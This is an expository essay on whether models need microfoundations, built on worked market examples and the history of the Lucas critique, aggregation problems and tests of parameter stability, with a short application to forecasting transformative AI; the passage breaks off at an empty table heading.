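# Are microfoundations required for useful models? Reduced-form and partial models in forecasting technology and transformative AI

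## What are microfoundations, reduced-form models and partial models?

In economics, a model has microfoundations if it derives the relations between totals, such as national spending and national income, from the behaviour of individual people and firms. Economists have argued since the 1970s over whether a model of a whole economy needs them. According to the Lucas critique, one argument that it does, relations fitted under one policy may shift when the policy changes, because people adapt to the new one. Sceptics reply that economics need not start from individuals, just as the natural sciences do not describe everything down to the molecule.

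Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have a version of the same dispute. Many of them want to know when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. They give their answers as timelines, which are probability distributions over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability or effect. Some timelines extend a curve that has risen steadily for years, while others are based on an explanation of why the curve rises. Forecasters disagree about how far to trust the curve without that explanation. Most of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, and can be introduced with the example of a very small market.

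### A market in two equations

Let p be the price of a good, q the quantity that changes hands and c the cost of making one unit. Buyers want q = 100 − p. Sellers offer q = p − c. The price settles where the two quantities agree:

100 − p = p − c, and therefore p = (100 + c)/2.

With a cost of 20 the price is 60. If the cost rises to 30, the price rises to 65.

The two equations at the start are a structural model. Each describes a separate decision, and the modeller intends each to still hold when the other changes. The solved equation, which gives the price from the cost alone, is the reduced form of that model. The model determines price and quantity, which are therefore called endogenous, and takes cost as given from outside, which makes it exogenous. Someone who had never heard of a demand curve could plot past prices against past costs, draw the line p = 50 + c/2 through the points,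 and correctly predict the price of 65.

Now suppose that a cheap substitute comes on the market and demand becomes q = 100 − 3p. The price is then (100 + c)/4, and a rise in cost from 20 to 30 raises it only from 30 to 32.5. The old line still gives 60 and 65, so it overstates the price and predicts twice the actual increase.

When the cost goes up by 10, sellers offer 10 fewer units at the old price, which leaves a shortage of 10. Under the old demand curve, each one-unit rise in price cuts the shortage by two units, one because buyers want less and one because sellers offer more, so the price has to rise by 5. Under the new curve, each one-unit rise cuts the shortage by four units, so the price has to rise by only 2.5.

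*A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947* (Christ 1951) gives a general rule for when a forecaster needs the structural equations. If the structure stays the same between the years that supplied the data and the years to be predicted, the reduced form is enough. If the structure changes, the forecaster needs the structural equations and must know how the change altered them. Christ added that a new public policy often amounts to a change of structure.

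A reduced-form model can often, but not always, predict the effect of a policy that has never been tried. Suppose the government charges sellers a tax of 10 on each unit sold. Sellers respond exactly as they would to a cost increase of 10, so the price rises by 5, as the fitted line predicts, even though nobody has ever levied the tax before. Haile (2021) states in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, a set of lecture slides on the misuse of both terms, that a reduced form can answer any "what if" question in which the mapping from outside causes to outcomes stays the same.

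A relation is invariant to a change in conditions if it continues to hold under that change, so whether a model is invariant depends on the change being considered. The line p = 50 + c/2, for example, is invariant to changes in cost and to a tax on sellers, but not to a change in what buyers want. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, makes the same point about the terms in a single fitted equation, where the coefficient on one variable may be structural for certain manipulations of that variable while the coefficient on another is not structural at all.

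### Strict and loose uses of the words

In the strict sense, a reduced form is a structural system solved for its outcomes, as in the market example, with endogenous variables on the left and exogenous variables and random disturbances on the right. Haile traces this textbook definition back at least to 1950. In the loose sense, "reduced-form" describes any fitted relation between aggregates, or between an aggregate and time, that does not represent the mechanism connecting them. Haile considers most current uses of the term wrong or incoherent, partly because every model simplifies the world, so a label for models that simplify would apply to all of them.

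The complaint is partly right, but forecasters use the word loosely, and the loose sense marks a real difference. Someone who has derived p = (100 + c)/2 from two curves can see which events would make it stop holding, while someone who has only plotted the points can't tell this from the line alone.

The meaning of "structural" has also changed. Heckman's *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (2010) says that a structural relation originally meant one that is invariant to a class of policy interventions and can therefore be used to forecast the effects of policies in that class. OpenSourceEcon's *Introduction to Structural Estimation*, an online textbook, instead defines a structural model as one whose relations come from the optimising choices of individuals, firms or other organisations. Only the textbook definition requires microfoundations.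 Lawrence Klein's model of the American economy, which Christ revised, had structural equations for investment, housing and wages, but its equation for consumer demand made total consumption a linear function of total income and a time trend, without representing individual consumers. A model can therefore be structural without having microfoundations, and much of the later dispute among economists was about whether such a model is good enough.

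### What data cannot settle

Structural equations are useful, but estimating them from the same data can fail even with unlimited observations. To show why, Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who mixes the true demand and supply equations in fixed proportions and passes off the result as one of the originals. Every data point that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the mixture.

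For example, in the market above, adding a quarter of the original demand equation to three quarters of the supply equation gives q = 25 + p/2 − 3c/4. This looks like a supply curve, since sellers offer more when the price is higher and less when the cost is higher. It also gives the same quantities as the true supply curve at both observed points, 40 units at a cost of 20 and a price of 60, and 35 units at a cost of 30 and a price of 65. Economists can tell that it is the wrong curve if they know that sellers care only about the margin between price and cost. In that case price and cost must have equal and opposite coefficients, but here the coefficients are 1/2 and −3/4. That knowledge has to come from outside the price and quantity data. Koopmans called it theory, and included in it what economists learn from interviews, experience, law and engineering.

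An even simpler model also leaves out cost. Suppose the cost has been rising by 2 a year, so the price has gone from 60 to 61 to 62. A forecaster can fit p = 60 + t, where t is the time in years, and extend the line. This is trend extrapolation, a forecast made by continuing a curve fitted to past data. The table compares the models one year after a starting point with a cost of 20. The last column rests on the generous assumption that the forecaster who uses curves has learned the new demand curve.

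| | Cost rises to 22, as usual | Cost jumps to 30 | Cost jumps to 30 and demand changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 61 | 65 | 32.5 |
| Trend in time | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Line fitted to cost | 61 | 65 | 65 |
| Demand curve with the false supply curve | 61 | 65 | 27.9 |
| Demand curve with the true supply curve | 61 | 65 | 32.5 |

All the models make the same predictions while conditions stay the same, so their accuracy in that period can't help us choose among them. Once demand changes, the false supply curve does better than the fitted line but still predicts incorrectly, and no one could have foreseen that error from its past performance.

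By the 1980s, many economists had lost confidence in structural estimates that changed greatly with the assumptions behind them (Heckman 2010). Many readers took a 1986 study by Robert LaLonde to show that standard structural methods could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that the comparison had included models that failed to match data from before the programme, and that the models that did match those data came close to the experimental result. On this evidence, extra structure can be useful, provided that researchers test it.

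### From individuals to totals

The demand curve q = 100 − p gives the total quantity demanded at each price, and a modeller who wants microfoundations has to say where it comes from. It could come from a hundred buyers who each want one unit. The keenest would pay at most 100, the next 99, and so on down to 1. Each buys if the price is below their maximum, so forty people buy at a price of 60 and thirty-five at 65. Combining those hundred decisions into one curve is called aggregation, which means going from many individual relations to one relation between totals or averages.

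A different population of buyers can produce the same demand curve. If a hundred identical buyers each buy 1 − p/100 units of something sold by weight, then at a price of 60 each buys 0.4 units and the total is again 40. We can't tell the two populations apart from data on total demand, and we don't need to if we only want to predict the effect of a cost increase. But the difference matters for other questions, such as what happens when buyers move away. If the fifty buyers with the lowest maximum prices leave the first market, demand at a price of 60 doesn't change, because none of them was buying. If fifty of the identical buyers leave the second, demand halves.

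Jacob Marschak concluded from this kind of case in 1953 that many policy questions require only some combination of the structural parameters, which is often much easier to estimate than the individual parameters. Heckman calls this Marschak's Maxim. If demand is q = a − bp and supply is q = d(p − c), the price rises by d/(b + d) for each unit of extra cost. That fraction is one half in the original market, and it would still be one half if buyers and sellers were both five times as responsive to price. The fraction is enough to predict a tax's effect on the price, without knowing b and d separately, but not to predict how far sales will fall.

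### Partial models

A partial model represents some causes and deliberately holds the rest fixed or leaves them out. The little market is partial because it takes as given buyers' incomes, the prices of other goods and the technology that sets the cost. A partial model can be structural, like the pair of curves, or reduced-form, like the line fitted to cost.

Leaving something out of a model is harmless if it stays constant or changes for reasons unrelated to the question, but causes problems if it responds to what is being modelled. Koopmans treated consumers' income as exogenous in one example, but acknowledged that sales in any market affect income to some extent, so a larger system might reveal problems that the small one conceals. In Haile's example of a monopolist, a theorist can take the product's quality as given and work out the price. A statistician fitting prices to quality in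 real data can't treat quality as given, because the firm probably chose it based partly on the same demand and cost conditions that affected the price.

### Three uses of a model

People use models for at least three purposes, and arguments about microfoundations often go wrong because the two sides have different purposes in mind. The first is forecasting under unchanged conditions, such as next year's price if buyers and sellers behave as before. The second is predicting the effect of a change, such as a tax or a substitute. The third is explaining correctly why an outcome came about. The false supply curve forecasts the price perfectly under the old demand curve, but the explanation it gives for the rise from 60 to 65 is wrong, even though the arithmetic works. It attributes the rise to a shortage of 7.5 units, which shrinks by 1.5 for each unit the price increases.

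The usual check on a forecasting model is an out-of-sample test, which compares its forecasts with data that were not used to build it. Christ's study is an early example. Andrew Marshall had tested Klein's equations on data from 1946 and 1947 and rejected several of them. Christ added those two years to the data, estimated a revised model, and kept 1948 back for the test. Holding data back matters because economists tend to choose a model after looking at the data. Christ warned that the standard formulas then overstate the precision of the estimates, because they assume that every restriction in the model came from prior knowledge.

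A good result in such a test is evidence about conditions like those of the test period. For example, the trend in time would have passed the test every year until the cost jumped.

### The word in AI forecasting

In economics, "microfoundations" refers to individual choice, but in arguments about AI people also use it for any causal mechanism beneath a trend. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes two ways to forecast what AI will be able to do. One extrapolates from past capabilities and their rate of change. For example, in 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that the whole distance would take a century or more. The other starts from the computing resources of the human brain, the supply of training data and the cost of feedback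 on different tasks. These are causes, but hardly any of them are choices by consumers or firms.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post about charts of AI revenue, bluntly demands a mechanism. Many companies and industries grow very fast for a few years, and if those trends continued, each would absorb the world economy. Nobody expects that, because everyone has some idea of what will stop the growth. The post concludes that future AI revenue depends on what happens to the technology, which a revenue chart cannot establish. This is a good objection to extrapolating a curve without limit. It is weaker against a forecast for the next year or two, which requires only some reason to expect that the causes of growth, whatever they are, will persist.

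Some models of AI's development and effects have microfoundations in a sense closer to the economist's. *GATE* (2025) models automation by AI and estimates its effects on economic growth. In the model, investment responds to AI progress, and expanding capital and computing power quickly is costly. A model that took investment as given would be partial in the same way as Koopmans's treatment of income.

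The choice of outcome also matters, because AI's abilities and its effects can arrive at different times. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* suggests that highly capable AI may arrive without transforming anything soon if firms fail to capture the returns on AI research, or if AI does little to speed up the other inputs that the research needs. Extrapolating a trend in test scores does not account for either obstacle.

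The choice of model can move a forecast by years. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a timelines model in April 2025 and a revised version, the *AI Futures Model*, later that year. The revisions, mainly to the part on the automation of AI research, shifted the group's median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, more than the new evidence from the intervening months did.

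## Why did economists begin to require microfoundations?

Economists began to require microfoundations in the 1970s, after a family of large models that had forecast well for years proved a poor guide to inflation policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas gave a general reason to expect such failures. Economists now call his argument the Lucas critique.

### The large models and the Phillips curve

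The large models of the 1960s were systems of equations fitted mostly to post-war data. In *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, a paper for a conference in June 1978, Lucas and Sargent described how economists built them. The economists took simple relations from the work of John Maynard Keynes, such as the dependence of consumption on income, and wrote each as an equation that left out almost every other variable. They usually treated variables the government controlled, such as tax rates and the money supply, as exogenous. By the mid-1950s, models of this kind tracked past data closely and were useful for short-term forecasting. To evaluate a policy, economists changed the path of a tax rate or of the money supply, kept the other equations the same and calculated the result.

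One group of equations covered wages and prices, and included a version of the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when wages or prices are rising fast. A. W. Phillips documented the pattern in 1958 with British wage data from 1861 to 1957, and Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow brought it into the debate on inflation policy in 1960. The earliest model Lucas knew of that included the trade-off was published by Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger in 1955.

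According to Lucas and Sargent, the models of the late 1960s predicted that the United States could keep unemployment at 4% if it accepted inflation of 4%, and many economists urged the government to accept that trade-off. In the 1970s inflation exceeded 10% a year, and unemployment reached its highest level since the 1930s. Lucas and Sargent conceded that the government's erratic policy was not the one the modellers had recommended. But the policy was inflationary on average, and according to the models this should have produced the lowest average unemployment of any decade since the 1940s.

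Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had both argued by 1968 that the trade-off could not last. A business that mistakes general inflation for stronger demand for its own product will expand, but only until it recognises the mistake. A permanent rise in inflation would therefore leave average unemployment where it was.

### The trade-off in numbers

A single equation captures this argument, with unemployment u and inflation both in per cent:

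u = 5 − 0.5(inflation − expected inflation)

Unemployment falls below 5% only while inflation is higher than people expect. Suppose they have expected 2% for many years. The equation then becomes

u = 6 − 0.5(inflation).

If inflation has varied between 1% and 3%, an economist who plots the data finds unemployment of 5.5% at 1% inflation and 4.5% at 3% inflation, and a straight line fits perfectly. Extending the line gives 4% unemployment at 4% inflation, which the real models also predicted, and 3% unemployment at 6% inflation.

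The government now raises inflation to 6% and keeps it there. The table shows what happens if people take a year to notice and then close half of the remaining gap between expected and actual inflation each year. The "adjusted line" is a forecast made by adding last year's error to the fitted line.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Fitted line | Adjusted line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
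| 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| Eventually | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The fitted line is exactly right in the first year, which might encourage the government to continue. Eventually unemployment returns to 5%, but inflation is now 6% instead of 2%. If the government then brings inflation back to 2% while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 7%. If the government had announced the original increase in inflation and everyone had believed it, unemployment would never have fallen.

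More data from the quiet years would not have helped. The 6 in the fitted line is 5 plus half of expected inflation, and the two parts can't be separated using data from a period when expectations never changed.

### Autonomous relations

Econometricians had worried about this kind of problem since the 1930s. In a 1938 memorandum, *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (in Hendry and Morgan 1995), the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch called Jan Tinbergen's statistical models of the business cycle extremely important, but objected that Tinbergen more or less took for granted that relations fitted to data were the relations of economic theory. According to Sergi's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Frisch's point was that the relations were not "autonomous", meaning that their parameters would change if policy changed.

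Trygve Haavelmo developed the idea in 1944 with the example of a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure precisely how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal, and use this relation to drive at a chosen speed. But the relation may fail if any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are much more autonomous, because they describe how some parts work regardless of what happens to the others.

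Haavelmo defined a relation's degree of autonomy by the range of possible economic structures in which it would still hold. Combining several relations into one never increases autonomy and usually reduces it. The line p = 50 + c/2 from the market example combines demand and supply, so it is less autonomous than either curve.

He also explained why a researcher might leave out a variable that later turns out to matter. A variable can be capable of strongly affecting an outcome but have no effect in a particular data set because it happened not to change. Expected inflation in the quiet years is an example. The data then look simpler than the theory, so the researcher drops the term that would have explained the later break.

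Autonomy is a matter of degree, and Haavelmo pointed out that any system of relations might follow from a more basic one. How basic the relations need to be depends on which changes are likely, and he thought that judging this required factual knowledge and intuition. His definition of autonomy doesn't require a relation to describe an individual.

### The argument of 1976

Lucas started with a mismatch between the theory of the large models and the way forecasters used them. In theory, a model had the form

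yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

The economy's state next period depends on its present state y, on policy and other outside influences x, on fixed parameters θ, such as the fraction of extra income that people spend, and on random shocks ε. If θ really is fixed, older data should help to estimate it. But forecasters rarely used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and changed the constant terms when recent forecasts had been consistently too high or too low.

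Lucas thought these were sensible things to do. They improve short-term forecasts, as in the table, where the adjusted line's error falls from 1 percentage point in year 2 to a quarter of a point in year 4. But they also suggest that θ drifts. If it does, the drift accumulates, so a model can predict the next few quarters well and still provide no information about a policy's long-run result.

Lucas argued that the parameters drift because they summarise people's decisions, which depend on their expectations, and those expectations depend partly on policy. He therefore replaced the fixed θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that policy follows. A new rule affects the economy directly and also by changing how people behave. In the numerical example, λ is the inflation rate that the government maintains. Once people have learned it, the constant in the fitted line is 5 + λ/2, which is 6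 when the government maintains 2% inflation and 8 when it maintains 6%.

Lucas applied the argument to consumption, investment and the Phillips curve. For consumption, he used Friedman's theory that people spend in proportion to their expected long-run income. A fitted equation can approximate expected income with a weighted average of past incomes. But if people know the government is about to raise their income permanently, they increase their spending by the full amount at once, while the fitted equation predicts a gradual increase.

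Lucas's investment example concerned a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by implicitly assuming that firms regarded every tax change as permanent. But a temporary credit gives firms an extra reason to buy before it ends. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, and calculated that introducing it would have about 4.5 times the effect implied by Hall and Jorgenson's method. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and acknowledged that a more realistic lag would probably reduce the ratio somewhat. Because their method understated the policy's effect in this example, Lucas's critique is not simply an argument that policy doesn't work.

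The Phillips curve example provides the strongest reason in the paper for modeling individuals rather than only totals. The equation u = 5 − 0.5(inflation − expected inflation) doesn't model individuals, yet it still held when inflation moved from 2% to 6%. In Lucas's model, though, the 0.5 can change too. Each seller sees the price of their own product and has to guess how much of an unexpected rise is general inflation. Suppose the variance of prices between markets is 3 and the variance of unexpected movements in the general price level is 1. A seller then attributes 3/(3 + 1), or three quarters, of the rise to their own market and increases output accordingly. If erratic policy raises the variance of the general level to 9, the fraction falls to 3/(3 + 9), or one quarter. Sellers then respond a third as strongly to the same surprise, so the coefficient falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, which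 someone with only the aggregate equation would have no reason to expect.

### What Lucas did not claim

Lucas called the success of forecasters who used fitted models "unquestioned" and expected their accuracy to improve. He concluded that his argument was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting but "fundamental" for policy evaluation. It matters for short-term forecasting when a policy changes behaviour immediately. For example, if the government imposes a temporary income tax surcharge, people try to maintain their spending, so the fraction of after-tax income that they spend jumps at once and a forecast for the next few months may be wrong.

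He did not attribute all drift to policy. In a footnote, he suggested that changes in production caused by new technology are probably well described by a random walk, in which each period adds an unpredictable step to the last value.

Lucas also described limits to his own approach. Economists can predict how people will respond to a policy only if they and those people share a view of what the policy is. He thought no conceivable model could forecast the consequences of a series of unannounced government decisions with no recognisable pattern. That would include models with microfoundations.

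### From a critique to a way of building models

Lucas and Sargent turned the critique into a research programme. They declared the existing models useless for guiding policy and saw no hope of repairing them. They proposed replacing them with equilibrium models, in which markets clear (supply equals demand) and people act in their own interests. These models also assume rational expectations, meaning that people make the best possible use of the information they have. Under this assumption, a change in the equation for policy implies particular changes in the equations for private behaviour, which can be calculated from the model, because people's decisions depend on their forecasts of policy. Lucas and Sargent admitted that nobody had yet built an equilibrium model as detailed as the large existing models, but hoped that the early versions would serve as prototypes.

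Another response was to keep the large models and change how they handled expectations. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* took versions of two existing models, assumed that people form expectations rationally, and simulated different rates of money growth. This approach meets Lucas's objection about expectations without rebuilding the whole model from individual choices.

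Academic macroeconomics mostly followed the other path. *Lucas on the Lucasian Transformation of Macroeconomics* (De Vroey, 2010) describes Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott as Lucas's successors. In 1977 they cited the Lucas critique to argue that attempts to stabilise the economy could make it less stable, and in 1982 they published the model that began the real business cycle school. The school's models explain booms and recessions as the combined result of optimal decisions by households and firms, typically in response to changes in productivity.

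Cochrane (2014) points out in *Lucas and Sargent Revisited* that these early models assumed flexible prices, but the wider programme did not depend on that assumption. New Keynesian economists kept the other ingredients and added sticky prices, which firms do not adjust immediately. The result was the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. It is dynamic because people plan over time, stochastic because random shocks hit the economy, and general equilibrium because it solves for all its markets together.

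By the 2000s the critique had become a standard argument for these models. Michael Woodford's *Interest and Prices* (2003) gave it as one of two reasons for building a model on individual optimisation. Sergi quotes a Bank of Israel report that calls the bank's DSGE model "immune" to the critique because it has microfoundations, and a Swiss National Bank report that makes a slightly more cautious claim. Other economists dispute that such models are immune, partly because they doubt that the assumptions about sticky prices would hold under a different policy.

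Not all governments adopted the requirement. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reported that the French Treasury was using a DSGE model alongside a structural model with no explicit microfoundations.

### Did the programme begin with Lucas?

Goutsmedt and colleagues dispute the usual story, in which Lucas discovered a flaw that the modellers had missed. They think his advice on how to build models restated a well-known problem, which they trace to Frisch's criticism of Tinbergen. Lucas himself wrote that most of his criticisms had been anticipated, and cited Tinbergen and Jacob Marschak among others.

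The search for foundations in individual choice was also older. Lucas and Sargent acknowledged that critics had complained about the lack of such foundations since macroeconomics began, and that Keynesian economists had used optimising theory to improve individual equations, including those for consumption and investment. But those economists still relied on the fitted model for the behaviour of the whole system.

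Sergi argues that Lucas's diagnosis was new in holding that parameters drift because modellers have not derived them from a properly stated individual decision problem. Goutsmedt and colleagues emphasise the timing of Lucas's paper, which offered both a rule for building models and an apparent explanation for the simultaneous rise of inflation and unemployment. Keynesians contested both. Klein wanted to study empirically how people form expectations instead of assuming that they do so rationally, and he, Alan Blinder and Otto Eckstein questioned whether the critique explained the events of the 1970s. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, later attributed the intermittent breakdown of econometric models to large unforeseen shifts instead.

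### A weak requirement and a strong one

Two claims have come out of this history. The weak claim is that a model needs microfoundations to predict the effects of a change in policy. The strong claim is that a model without microfoundations is never acceptable, whatever its purpose or track record.

Lucas made the weak claim in 1976. Lucas and Sargent also accepted that a fitted reduced form is enough for forecasts that don't depend on a choice of policy, although they called such forecasting sophisticated extrapolation that requires no understanding of economics. Even for policy, they wrote that whether a model is structural is an empirical question, and that if the large models had kept stable parameters when conditions changed, there would have been reason to doubt the theoretical objections. Woodford's argument is also a version of the weak claim, since it is about comparing alternative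 monetary policies.

The real business cycle economists came closest to the strong claim. On Sergi's account, they held that microfoundations were both necessary and sufficient for stable parameters, so a good record could not justify a model without them. Keynesians replied that either kind of model might prove stable or unstable, and that economists had to test which. Lucas and Sargent sometimes leaned towards the strong claim too. *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics* (2022) observes that they criticised the Keynesians most harshly for abandoning the classical postulates that markets clear and people pursue their own interests. That objection would stand even if the Keynesian models had predicted the effects of policy correctly.

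The strong claim follows from the weak one only if predicting the effects of policy is the only worthwhile use of a model, which is hard to reconcile with Lucas's praise for the forecasters. The weak claim also needs evidence in each case, because an aggregate equation may hold under one policy change and fail under another, as the Phillips curve example shows. Lucas wrote in the 1981 introduction to his collected papers that the presumption of invariance to policy "must be defended on empirical, not logical grounds", and that the defence would presumably vary with the application.

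## Do microfoundations keep a model valid when conditions change?

Microfoundations alone do not keep a model valid when conditions change. They help if the modeller has described individual behaviour correctly and aggregated it correctly, but economists have found serious problems with both steps.

### Adding up different people

Suppose two households each spend a fixed amount plus a constant fraction of their income. If the fraction is 0.7 for both, total spending depends only on total income, and moving 100 from one household to the other changes nothing. If the fractions are 0.9 and 0.5, moving 100 from the first household to the second cuts total spending by 40 with no change in total income. An equation that relates total spending to total income would then fail after any tax reform that redistributed income between them, even though neither household had changed its spending rule.

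In 1953 Terence Gorman worked out when this problem disappears. At given prices, each person's demand for a good must have the form

qᵢ = aᵢ + b mᵢ,

where mᵢ is the person's income. The term aᵢ can differ between people, but b has to be the same for everyone. Adding up gives

Q = (sum of the aᵢ) + bM,

so total demand depends on total income M and not on how people share it, and an economist can treat the whole population as one consumer. In practice this means that rich and poor must spend an extra pound in the same way. Economists have since found somewhat more general conditions, but Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, considered even those extremely restrictive. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, asked when a single agent can inherit the structure of the population's preferences. They found that everyone's utility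 would have to be linear in what they receive, which rules out the usual assumption that each extra unit is worth less than the last.

Without Gorman's condition, one might still hope that rational individuals produce an orderly total. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that they need not. The simplest version of their result concerns people who trade goods they already own. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want minus the amount they have. When economists add this up over everyone, three properties carry over from the individual to the total:

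- Excess demand changes continuously as prices change.
- The total value of excess demand across all goods is zero, because people spend exactly what they have.
- Only relative prices matter.

No other property carries over. Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, some population of textbook consumers has that function as its total excess demand, as long as no price is too close to zero.

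So rational buyers don't guarantee a downward-sloping demand curve such as q = 100 − p. A price change also alters the value of what people own, so total demand for a good can rise with its price over some range. Supply and demand may then balance at several prices, some of them unstable, and we can't predict from theory alone where the price will settle after a tax.

Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that the problem remains even if everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income. Diversity sometimes helps. Werner Hildenbrand found that if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below, demand curves for the whole population slope down even if some individuals' don't. In an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, widely dispersed preferences make the equilibrium unique and stable even if nobody optimises, as long as people stay within their budgets.

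### The representative agent

According to Kirman, macroeconomists wanted microfoundations and a unique, stable equilibrium, and got both by assuming that a whole sector behaves like one person. The choices of this "representative agent" are supposed to equal the sum of everyone's choices.

The assumption of a representative agent can make a model fail under a new policy even if nobody's tastes change. For example, when a regulator limits how much investors can borrow to buy shares, the limit affects only those who were borrowing heavily. The representative investor for the market before the change will differ from the one for the market afterwards, so the first is a poor guide to the policy's effect.

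Defenders of microfoundations have another argument that doesn't depend on forecasting, the second of the two reasons in Michael Woodford's *Interest and Prices*. Unlike an equation relating total spending to total income, a model built from households' preferences provides a measure of welfare, so economists can judge a policy by how much better off it makes people.

But a representative agent can prefer a situation that everyone in the economy considers worse. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984. In a simpler example, Ann wants only food. Ben spends half his income on food and half on clothing, and ranks his options by multiplying the two quantities. Clothing always costs 1.

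| Situation | Price of food | Ann's food | Ben's food | Ben's clothing | Total food | Total clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 4 | 45 | 10 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| C | 4 | 22 | 21 | 84 | 43 | 84 |

A representative agent who chooses the totals must prefer A to B, because A has more food and the same amount of clothing. The agent must also prefer B to C, because it spent 260 in B when it could have bought the goods in C for 256 at the same prices. The agent therefore prefers A to C. But Ann and Ben both prefer C to A, because Ann has more food in C and Ben's product rises from 1,600 to 1,764.

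This can also happen when income doesn't move between people, as in Jerison's example, where each person receives a fixed share of total income. The welfare argument therefore supports models of actual households much more strongly than models with a representative household. Bruegel's *Microfoundations in Macroeconomics* (2012), a round-up of the debate, cites Kevin Hoover's review of Woodford's book, in which Hoover describes the representative agent as just another aggregate presented as an individual.

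The assumption also makes models harder to test. If a representative-agent model fits badly, either the theory of behaviour is wrong or the population doesn't behave like one person. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, separated the two possibilities by building an artificial economy. Its households differ, cannot insure fully against bad luck, and cannot freely vary their hours of work. A single household would need very strange or unstable preferences for its choices to match the economy's totals. Economists often get the same result with American data, so an apparent change in tastes may come from adding up different households. In later work with Frank Schorfheide, Chang and Kim warned that the estimated parameters of a representative-agent model may change when policy changes, which microfoundations were supposed to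 prevent.

Defenders respond by modelling many different households. The modeller computes each type's decisions and adds them up, so the model doesn't need Gorman's condition. This changes some conclusions. Recessions tend to do little harm in models with one household, but have much larger effects on unemployment and wealth in models with many. Bruegel also reports that in models with many households, expected inflation hurts the poor, who hold more of their wealth in cash, and causes large losses for older, wealthy households that own bonds.

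These models avoid the objection to the representative agent, but they make rational expectations a more demanding assumption. Future interest rates and wages depend on how wealth is distributed, so a household that forecasts them rationally has to forecast the whole distribution. In a 2025 essay, *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Benjamin Moll argues that this is unrealistic and makes the models very hard to solve, especially for questions about financial crises. He wants economists to find another way to model expectations, one that people could plausibly use and that keeps some protection against the Lucas critique.

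### Calvo pricing

Most New Keynesian models include an assumption introduced by Guillermo Calvo in 1983. In each period, every firm has the same fixed chance of being able to change its price, however long ago it last did so. A firm that gets the chance chooses the best price it can, knowing it may have to keep that price for a while. The choice of price has a microfoundation, but the modeller sets the chance of making that choice directly instead of deriving it from firms' decisions.

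The chance matters a great deal for the model's predictions. The New Keynesian Phillips curve is

inflation = β(expected inflation next period) + κ(output gap),

where the output gap is the difference between actual output and what output would be if all prices were flexible, and β is slightly below 1. If θ is the fraction of firms that keep their old price in a given quarter, κ is proportional to (1 − θ)(1 − βθ)/θ. Setting β to 1 for simplicity, this expression is 1/12 when three quarters of firms keep their price, and 1/2 when half of them do. Inflation therefore responds six times as strongly to the output gap in the second case.

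The value of θ might change with inflation. When inflation is 2% a year, a firm that leaves its price alone for a year ends up charging about 2% too little, which it may not mind. At 20%, few firms would wait that long. An economist who uses the model to study a high-inflation policy, with a θ estimated when inflation was low, is repeating the mistake Lucas criticised.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, tested whether this happens. They estimated a New Keynesian model of the United States in which some parameters could drift over time and people knew this. Structural parameters for private behaviour should stay fixed when monetary policy changes, but the estimates showed both sets of parameters drifting, and the changes in the pricing parameters were correlated with inflation. This is strong evidence against treating the Calvo probability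 as fixed, but weaker evidence against microfoundations in general, because a model in which firms decide when to change prices might account for the drift.

### Tests across a change in monetary policy

In October 1979, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, the US Federal Reserve changed how it conducted monetary policy and became much more aggressive against inflation. According to the Lucas critique, equations that describe behaviour only in terms of the past should have stopped holding at about that time, while equations derived from forward-looking choices should have kept holding. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested both predictions with quarterly data from 1966 to 1997.

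Estrella and Fuhrer compared small models of inflation, output and interest rates with the same monetary policy equation. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depend on their own past values and on past values of each other or the interest rate. In the forward-looking model, which other economists had derived from optimising behaviour, they depend on what people expect to happen next. A third model added persistent random shocks to the forward-looking one. Estrella and Fuhrer tested how much better each model fitted when its parameters for inflation and output could differ before and after the change. They also estimated the models on data up to 1979 and compared the predictions with what happened later.

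| Model | P-value for stable parameters | Correlation between predicted and actual inflation after 1979 |
|---|---|---|
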